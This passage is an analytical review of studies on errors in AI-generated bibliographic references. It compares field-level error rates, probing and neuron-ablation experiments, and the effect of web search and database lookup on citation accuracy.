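The figure of 14 is probably too low because the definition of whole substitution is strict. The judging model never traced a year, issue number or entry type to another paper, so only six fields could count towards the three required. When GPT-5 returned the wrong paper on kidney surgery, the entry qualified with exactly three fields: the title, venue and DOI. If GPT-5 had left out the DOI, the same mistake would have counted as mixed.

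Substitution would still be uncommon under a looser definition. The judge traced about 1% of all fields, or roughly 230, to another paper. At least 42 of these are in the 14 entries, so at most about 200 entries, or 15% of the faulty ones, contain such a field. Some of these fields are preprint DOIs for the right paper.

Substitution becomes much more common when the request is vague. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 partial descriptions of 104 computer science papers, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". With web search, the model returned the wrong paper for 18.6% of requests and no paper for 30.1%. For another 23.1%, it found the right paper but left out or misstated something. The share of wrong papers barely fell when the model could search a bibliographic database, so the main cause was probably that some descriptions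 fitted several papers. Rao and Callison-Burch gave the full title and first author, which made this mistake much less likely.

### Checking author, venue and year

Rao and Callison-Burch say that checking the author, venue and year is enough to detect a substituted paper. In their own example, only the venue revealed the substitution, because the paper GPT-5 returned had the right first author and year. If that author had published both papers in the same journal that year, the entry would have passed all three checks. Prompts that name the first author make such cases more likely, because a model tends to look for other papers by that person. Comparing the title with the one in the request would easily catch them.

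The three checks would also miss most of the other errors. The number of entries with an error in at least one of the three fields is the sum of the separate counts, minus the overlaps between pairs, plus T, the number with all three wrong:

249 + 327 + 346 − 184 − 191 − 284 + T = 263 + T

Given the same overlaps, T is between about 141 and 184, so the checks would flag between 400 and 450 of the 1,372 faulty entries, or about a third. The other faulty entries have the right first author, venue and year but an error in the title, volume, issue, pages, DOI or entry type. Roughly 300 of them have a missing or wrong DOI.

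This doesn't contradict the advice, which was only about substituted papers. But a reader who wants a correct reference has to check more than three fields, and anyone who has the true record open to check the venue can compare the rest at the same time.

### References that someone has already caught

Studies of fabricated references in published papers give a different impression, because they find several wrong fields in most cases. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 papers from a leading machine learning conference and listed 100 hallucinated references from 53 of them in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*. Their employer, GPTZero, makes software for detecting AI-generated text.

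*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* classes 66 of these 100 references as total fabrications, 27 as mixtures of real and false details, four as real identifiers attached to the wrong work, two as unfilled templates and one as an invented but plausible title. It reports that all 100 were "compound" failures, and Rao and Callison-Burch cite this as evidence that several fields fail at once.

The 100% is a product of the method and counts labels rather than wrong fields. Ansari, who did all the coding alone, gave every reference a primary and a secondary category. The categories also overlap. Of the 66 totally fabricated references, 50 received "plausible invented title" as their second category, although a totally fabricated reference has an invented title by definition.

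Shmatko and colleagues identify only one wrong field, the author list, in at least three of the references. For example, "Expectation maximization pseudo labels" is a real paper, but the reference credits it to nine people who did not write it, and the comment lists no other error. The comments may be incomplete, so these references could contain other errors.

Most of the 100 references clearly had errors in more than one field. One combined the title "Deepfm: a factorization-machine based neural network for ctr prediction" with a different paper's authors, year and venue. Another took its title from one paper, most of its authors from a second and its arXiv number from a third. Zhao and colleagues inspected the output of four models and found similar combinations, including author lists assembled from real surnames in the right research area. Each part of such a reference looks correct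 alone, so checking one field can easily miss the problem.

But the list of 100 can't show how often errors occur together, because of how its references were selected. GPTZero's software flags references that it can't find online, and people then decide which of these a model probably wrote. Shmatko and colleagues exclude dead links, missing page numbers and other mistakes that a human could plausibly have made. A reference with the right title and authors but one wrong digit in the volume number would rarely make the list, even if a model had written it.

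*Testing Our Foundations* has a similar problem. When a reference's title matched the publisher's records, the researchers examined it only if its author list disagreed with the record. They would therefore have missed a reference with a real title, the right authors and invented page numbers. All 17 references in which they found a real title with false details had invented authors, but because of this selection, they are weak evidence that author errors accompany other errors.

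An audit that starts with every reference avoids some of this selection. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* covers all 9,281 references in 50 survey papers on AI. Its automated checks found 41 real works with a faulty DOI or arXiv number, about three times the 13 fabricated references identified in the whole audit. The audit did not systematically check volumes or page numbers, so it probably missed many other small errors. People rather than language models may have made some of the errors it found.

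Nine of the 13 fabrications mixed details of real works with invented ones. Two of the nine had the correct arXiv number. One of these cited "Self-Refine" with an invented author list and "with GPT-4" added to the title, and looking up its arXiv number would have seemed to confirm the reference. An automated comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine, and the researcher found the others by reading the entries. Two of the 50 surveys contained 11 of the 13 fabrications.

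### Looking for errors inside the model

If one internal failure caused all the errors in a reference, a wrong title and a wrong author list might produce the same pattern in the model's activations. Chen and colleagues looked for such a pattern in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using references the model had generated from memory.

The researchers put each finished reference into a fixed layout, with tags around the title, authors, venue, year and DOI, and ran the text back through the model. At every token, each of the model's 64 layers produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. For each field and layer, they trained a probe to predict from these numbers whether the field was correct. The author probe, for instance, used only hidden states from the tokens of author names.

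The probes were logistic regressions, which multiply each number by a weight and add up the results. The researchers balanced the correct and incorrect examples. They trained the probes on 80% of the topics and tested them on the rest, so a probe could not score well by memorizing which topics had errors.

The score is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen token from a wrong field above one from a correct field. The probes scored 0.81 to 0.92 on their own field and 0.46 to 0.59 on the others, where 0.5 is chance. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model represents errors in each field separately.

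The probes read the hidden states of tokens the model had already written, so they don't show that it represented a field as wrong before writing it. They may also rely partly on the tokens themselves. The year probe scored highest at layer 2 (0.83) and got worse in later layers. At layer 2, a hidden state still mostly reflects the token and its immediate surroundings, so a probe could do fairly well by learning that some years are wrong more often than others. The author probe improved from 0.89 at layer 8 to 0.94 at layer 46, which suggests that later layers add some information, but most of its performance was already possible at layer 8.

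### Separate signals or different kinds of token

When a probe is trained on names and tested on DOIs, both the field containing the errors and the kind of token change. The probe may have learned to detect generic surnames, which would be useless for judging digits even if the model also had a general signal for "this is probably wrong". Training does not force a probe to use a general signal if clues specific to names work better.

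Two results suggest that differences in token type don't fully explain why the probes failed to transfer between fields. Years and DOIs both contain many digits, yet the probes did not transfer between them either. The comparison is imperfect, because DOIs also contain letters and punctuation, and a year has only a few plausible values. Chen and colleagues also repeated the test on Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct, and the probes transferred noticeably better between fields, although names and digits are different kinds of token in that model too. The sharp separation between fields found in Qwen may therefore not be typical.

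A better test would read every field's hidden state at the same kind of token, such as its closing tag. The researchers could also train one probe on four fields together and test it on the fifth, which would favor signals that the fields share. If both tests still gave scores near 0.5, it would be much more convincing that the fields have separate error signals.

### Switching neurons off

Chen and colleagues then tried to find the neurons responsible for errors in each field. They measured how much each of about 1.77 million neurons contributed to its layer's output, averaged over the field's tokens. They used a regression that sets most weights to zero to find the neurons that best predicted errors. They repeated the regression on 20 random halves of the data and kept the neurons that were selected in more than 60% of these runs and were more active when the field was wrong.

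To test whether these neurons cause errors, the researchers multiplied their activations by a fixed number while the model wrote new references. Multiplying by 0 switches a neuron off, and multiplying by 4 amplifies it. As a control, they switched off randomly chosen neurons. The table shows the percentage of references in which the target field was correct.

| Target field | Neurons chosen | Model unchanged | Chosen neurons off | Chosen neurons × 4 | Random neurons off |
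| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Title | 224 | 76.3 | 82.8 | 4.7 | 59.9 |
| Authors | 78 | 17.5 | 23.7 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| Year | 129 | 48.5 | 46.5 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| Venue | 51 | 41.2 | 35.1 | 31.6 | 35.2 |
| DOI | 30 | 54.6 | 55.2 | 38.1 | 49.1 |

Suppressing the neurons raised accuracy for some fields and lowered it for others, although the abstract states that it "improves performance across fields". Accuracy rose by 6.5 percentage points for titles and 6.2 for authors, barely changed for DOIs, and fell by 2.0 points for years and 6.1 for venues. The average gain was about one point.

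The average gain is larger in the study's statistical test, at 8.6 points, because the test compares the chosen neurons with random ones instead of with the unchanged model. Most of that gain comes from the drop in accuracy when random neurons were switched off, which averaged 7.6 points. Even this comparison narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.062).

Each condition covered only about 100 references, so a gain of six points means about six more correct titles or author lists. With samples this small, a difference would have to be about 11 points to be significant at the 5% level. Switching off a few random neurons out of 1.77 million also lowered the title score by 16 points, which is surprising and suggests that scores in this setup move a lot after any small change.

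Amplifying the chosen neurons did more harm, lowering accuracy for all five target fields. This is better evidence that the neurons matter, but the researchers did not amplify random neurons for comparison. The damage also sometimes spread beyond the target field. With the title neurons amplified, the model got no author lists right and only 2.4% of DOIs, which looks more like a general breakdown than a fault in recalling titles.

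Amplifying the DOI neurons lowered DOI accuracy but raised accuracy in the other four fields. The author score rose to 23.7%, the same score the model reached when the researchers switched off the 78 author neurons. The improvement from switching off the author neurons therefore isn't evidence that they cause author errors.

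## What web search and database lookup change

Web search lets a model copy a reference's details instead of generating them from its training. But the three models that Rao and Callison-Burch tested with search still got wrong or omitted 16.4% of fields, and they did much worse on new papers than on famous ones. Fetching the record from a database corrects many of these errors, especially in issue numbers, DOIs and page numbers, as long as the lookup starts from the right paper.

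None of the tests described here ran the same model on the same requests with and without search, so it is hard to say how much search itself helps each field. DOI accuracy was much higher in Rao and Callison-Burch's test than in the one by Chelli and colleagues. Rao and Callison-Burch credit search for the difference, but their models were also newer, and their prompts named the paper.

### Find, read, write

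A model with search has to find the paper, read a record of it and write the fields. The chance of a fully correct entry is therefore a product:

P(all fields right) = P(right paper) × P(good record | right paper) × P(fields written correctly | good record)

The first step fails when the search returns the wrong paper or nothing. Consulting more sources does not necessarily improve accuracy. GPT-5 consulted a median of 50 sources per entry, Claude Sonnet 4.6 consulted 10 and Gemini 3 Flash consulted 8, but Gemini was the most accurate.

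At the second step, the model has found the right paper, but the page lacks some details or describes the preprint. Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026), in *MuninAI*, describe a research assistant that marks author names as "unknown" when it can't obtain them. They reason that a model may take a blank field to mean that the field doesn't apply, while "unknown" indicates that it shouldn't guess.

At the third step, the model can change or drop details it has just read. Szeider found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes "corrected" unfamiliar names to more common ones, turning Ma'mon Abu Hammad into Manal Abu Hammad. It also invented page numbers when it couldn't find the real ones.

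### Famous, little-cited and new papers

The table shows the percentage of fields that Rao and Callison-Burch's three models got right for each group of papers. The recent papers came out in 2025 or 2026.

| Field | Highly cited | Little cited | Recent | Drop from highly cited to recent, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pages | 93.2 | 74.9 | 41.4 | 51.8 |
| DOI | 90.0 | 73.0 | 52.2 | 37.8 |
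| Volume | 89.8 | 82.5 | 57.2 | 32.6 |
| Year | 98.7 | 88.3 | 67.0 | 31.7 |
| Venue | 97.4 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 30.4 |
| Entry type | 99.4 | 92.0 | 72.4 | 27.0 |
| Title | 90.6 | 74.4 | 71.6 | 19.0 |
| Author | 97.3 | 90.4 | 79.8 | 17.5 |
| Issue number | 74.1 | 71.5 | 59.3 | 14.8 |
| All fields | 92.7 | 82.0 | 65.0 | 27.7 |

Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that, among the identifying details, accuracy fell least for the author field because search results show authors' names prominently. A simpler explanation is that the prompt supplied the first author's name. Accuracy fell least overall for the issue number, but that was already the least accurate field for famous papers.

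The models searched for 97.4% of entries overall and for more than 97% of the recent papers, so a failure to search can't explain the drop. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that models rely heavily on memory even when they can search. Memory probably helps with famous papers, but new papers are also harder to find because fewer web pages describe them and databases take time to add them.

GPT-5's results on AI papers show that memory can't be the whole explanation. Its knowledge cutoff was October 2024, yet it got 59.7% of fields right for papers from 2025 and 34.6% for papers from 2026. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute this difference to how quickly search engines index new papers.

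A lack of information on the web doesn't explain all the errors either. On the same recent papers, Gemini got 83.4% of fields right, GPT-5 56.9% and Claude 54.7%. Gemini's knowledge cutoff was January 2025, so it must have found most of those details online. Either GPT-5's and Claude's search tools didn't find the same pages, or the models made worse use of what they found, but the test can't show which.

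### Copied or remembered

Rao and Callison-Burch describe a common failure in which a model finds the right paper but writes its details from memory instead of copying them. The claim about memory is an inference, because the companies' interfaces list the web pages a search returned but don't show which page, if any, supplied a particular field. A wrong page range looks the same whether the model misremembered it or copied it from a faulty reference list.

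GPT-5 can produce a mostly correct reference from memory. It wrote 49 entries without searching, 48 of them for highly cited papers, and got 85.1% of their fields right. Its average for highly cited papers was 91.7%, so searching might have improved these entries too.

Researchers could test the explanation by giving a model a web page about a famous paper with one page number changed. A model that copies from the page would repeat the false number, while one that writes from memory would often give the true one.

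### Looking up a record by identifier

Rao and Callison-Burch also built a small program called clibib, which takes an identifier such as a DOI or PMID and fetches the matching record from the Zotero Translation Server, a service that draws on Crossref, PubMed and other databases. An identifier leads to a single record, and no language model writes any part of it. Clibib also accepts titles, but these are less reliable because one title can match several records.

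They connected the program to the models in two ways. In the single-stage design, the model can use both web search and the lookup program. It searches for the paper's DOI or web address, sends what it finds to the program and writes an entry from the result. Google's interface did not allow both tools in the same request, so this test covers only GPT-5 and Claude.

In the two-stage design, the model first writes an entry using web search alone. Software then fetches the database record and gives the model both versions in a new prompt. The prompt tells the model to use the database's values if the titles match and to keep its own entry if they don't.

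The table shows the percentage of fields that were right under each design, and the percentage of previously correct fields that became wrong.

| Model | Search only | Single-stage | Two-stage | New errors, single-stage | New errors, two-stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 81.4 | 86.7 | 92.5 | 4.3 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.4 | 84.0 | 87.2 | 5.3 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9 | Not tested | 94.9 | Not tested | 1.0 |

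Across all three models, the two-stage design raised the share of fully correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3%. Accuracy rose by 22.1 points for issue numbers, 14.9 for DOIs and 13.0 for page numbers. The single-stage design also helped most with numbers and identifiers, raising accuracy by 19.1 points for issue numbers and 9.0 for volumes, but by less than two points for titles, years, authors and venues.

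The single-stage design made 4.8% of previously correct fields wrong, compared with 0.8% for the two-stage design. The single-stage design corrected 1,277 errors and introduced 592, almost one new error for every two it fixed. Rao and Callison-Burch think the two-stage design works better because the model does not have to search and revise at the same time.

But the two designs started with different information. In the published algorithm, the two-stage lookup takes the web address, DOI or title from the data about the paper, not from the model's entry. These data appear to come from the benchmark itself, so the paper was already identified for the two-stage lookup, while the single-stage model had to find it. This could explain why GPT-5 corrected 57.1% of the fields taken from other papers with the two-stage design but only 15.1% with the single-stage design.

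The gain for DOIs is especially hard to interpret because the lookup could start from the DOI that the model had failed to supply. Someone with only a faulty reference would not have that DOI, so 78.3% is probably optimistic for ordinary use. A fairer comparison would give both designs the same starting information.

Database lookup also finds no record for some papers. In the single-stage test, this happened in 11.1% of lookups overall, 14.7% of those for recent papers and 18.2% of those for AI papers. Accuracy on recent papers rose only from 55.8% to 60.4%, although 85.3% of their lookups returned a record, so missing records explain only part of the remaining error.

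A model can sometimes fill these gaps. Kodali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas*, found that prompting GPT produced more references and filled more fields than a Crossref lookup. But a fuller reference isn't necessarily more accurate, since a model can invent a value for an empty field.

### When the tool and the answer key share a source

Rao and Callison-Burch used clibib both to correct the models' entries and to build much of their answer key. If a Zotero record contains the wrong page range, an entry that copies it could count as correct, so the measured gains could partly reflect agreement with Zotero instead of real improvement.

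In reply, they compared materials science with AI, medicine and quantum computing. For those three subjects, they had also checked the answer key against a second database, either PubMed or DBLP, which covers computer science. They had no second database for materials science. The two-stage design raised accuracy by 9.8 points in the three checked subjects but by only 2.8 points in materials science. If shared errors had inflated the results, materials science should have gained the most.

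This is a reasonable argument, but the second databases missed many of the papers. DBLP matched only 22 of the original 250 quantum computing papers, and PubMed matched 148 of the 250 medical ones. Rao and Callison-Burch also suggest that materials science gained little because the lookup found fewer of its papers, but in the single-stage test 93.4% of materials science lookups succeeded, more than in AI or medicine. Checking a sample of the corrected fields against the published papers would be more convincing.

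### Keeping the model out of the final copy

Szeider went further and tested a method in which the model doesn't write the entry. He compared three methods on vague descriptions of 104 papers, running each method three times. In the first, the model had only web search. In the second, it searched DBLP and wrote the entries itself. In the third, it searched DBLP and passed only the chosen record's key to a program, which saved DBLP's own entry to a file, changing only the label that a manuscript uses to cite it.

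The first two columns of figures are percentages of all requests. The last is calculated from them.

| Method | Right paper found | Fully correct entry | Fully correct, if the right paper was found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web search | 51.3 | 28.2 | 55 |
| DBLP search, model writes | 83.6 | 47.1 | 56 |
| DBLP search, direct export | 82.7 | 82.7 | 100 |

Searching DBLP made the model much better at finding papers but hardly any better at writing complete entries for them. Exporting entries directly from DBLP solved the second problem, but its 100% result follows from the study's design. Szeider took all the papers from DBLP and used its entries as the answer key, so a mistake in DBLP would have counted as correct.

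When the model wrote entries from DBLP's search results, none contained a wrong value, but 36.5% of requests produced an incomplete entry, often without a DOI, volume or page numbers. Rao and Callison-Burch say that the model was reconstructing these entries from memory, but that would probably have produced at least a few wrong values. The model may never have received some of the missing details, since Szeider lists DOIs among the data that DBLP returns but does not mention volumes or page numbers.

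With direct export, the model cannot alter any field, but it still chooses the paper. It chose the wrong one for 15.7% of requests, only slightly less often than with web search.

Suppose someone asks for Walters and Wilder's article and the model picks Wiesmann and Võ's. Direct export then produces a reference to the wrong article in which all the fields match each other. If the model had written the reference itself, the title might not have matched the DOI, and a checker could have noticed.

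Fischer and colleagues consider a DOI that leads to the wrong paper worse than one that leads nowhere, because their assistant would quote the wrong paper accurately and none of its checks would detect a problem. They therefore let the model request papers by title, since a person reading the log is more likely to notice a wrong title than a wrong DOI. The assistant can also flag a DOI that appears in neither the user's message nor an earlier search result, which would catch many invented DOIs but not one copied from the wrong search result.

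Lookup also repeats any errors in the database, such as the false page numbers that Kriváchy found in Springer Nature's data.

### Research agents and newer chatbots

Research agents run many searches before they write a report, and several now invent few or no references. It is less clear which fields they get wrong. Hell and colleagues provide the most detailed figures, from a mid-2025 test of three systems with search. ChatGPT Deep Research got every field right in 78% of 139 references, compared with 23% for ChatGPT-4o and 19% for Gemini, so search alone did not guarantee accurate references.

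Of the 399 faulty references to real papers that could be checked field by field, 306 had the wrong first author, 181 the wrong title, 124 the wrong journal and 105 the wrong year.

Hell and colleagues looked papers up by DOI, which may have inflated the count of author errors. But a wrong DOI would usually make the title look wrong too, and at least 125 references had the right title and the wrong first author. Some of these mismatches may reflect differences in how names were written, because the study also counted partial disagreements. Its figures are also inconsistent, with 716 errors when added up by field but 841 when added up by reference. The study does not report errors by field for Deep Research.

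More recent tests report lower error rates for some systems but do not break the errors down by field. In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked three search-enabled chatbots to find studies on 20 medical questions. Of the 7,676 citations that matched a real study, 3.0% contained an error such as a wrong lead author, year or page range. The rate was 5.9% for Claude Sonnet 5, 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 0.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The prompts did not ask for full references, so a chatbot could make fewer errors by giving fewer details.

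Kutluay and Kondil found many more errors when they asked ChatGPT-5.3 for references with search switched on. Of 45 references, 19 were real but contained an error, and another 15 did not match any article in PubMed. Some of those 15 may have been real, because the study also put books and guidelines in that category.

In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) asked seven research agents to find older papers on calcium binding in heart muscle. Five of the agents, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, invented no references. Of the 60 distinct references from Qwen3.7-Plus, 27 did not exist, 31 described real papers with errors in the authors, year or journal, and two were fully correct.

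*ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that writes research papers and reports an audit of one of those papers. All nine references were real, but one gave the year as 2018 instead of 2011. Nine references are too few to show which part of a reference such a system gets wrong most often.

### Which field to check first

The DOI can be the best field to check first even when other fields have more errors. Opening it takes a few seconds and usually shows the true title, authors, journal and year, so a reader can check most of the reference at once.

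For references written from memory, two studies support opening the DOI first, although their results seem to disagree about what to check. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* tested GPT-4o and found the most errors in DOIs and the fewest in author lists, at 14.9%. Topaz and colleagues found errors in almost half the author lists, but they had first selected references with a working identifier. If the DOI leads to the right title, the author list should be checked next, starting with the second name, because models often get the first author right and invent the others. If it doesn't, a search for the title will show whether the paper exists.

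The first thing to check in a reference written with search is whether the model found the paper the reader wanted. The next things to check depend on the paper's age. For a paper from the past year or two, the page numbers and DOI are the most likely to be missing or wrong. The most common problem in references to famous older papers is a missing issue number, which rarely prevents anyone from finding the paper. The author list is also worth checking for missing names.

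If the reference comes directly from a database, the reader should check that the record describes the right paper and version, and that it doesn't list an article number as a page range. There is little point in checking every digit for copying errors.

When one field of a reference is wrong, it is safer to replace the whole reference with the database record than to correct that field alone. Bernstein and colleagues noticed that when ChatGPT-5 gave the wrong journal, the volume and pages were often wrong too, so correcting only the journal would leave those errors in place. Topaz and colleagues similarly recommend that software retrieve the full record instead of leaving the model to complete it.
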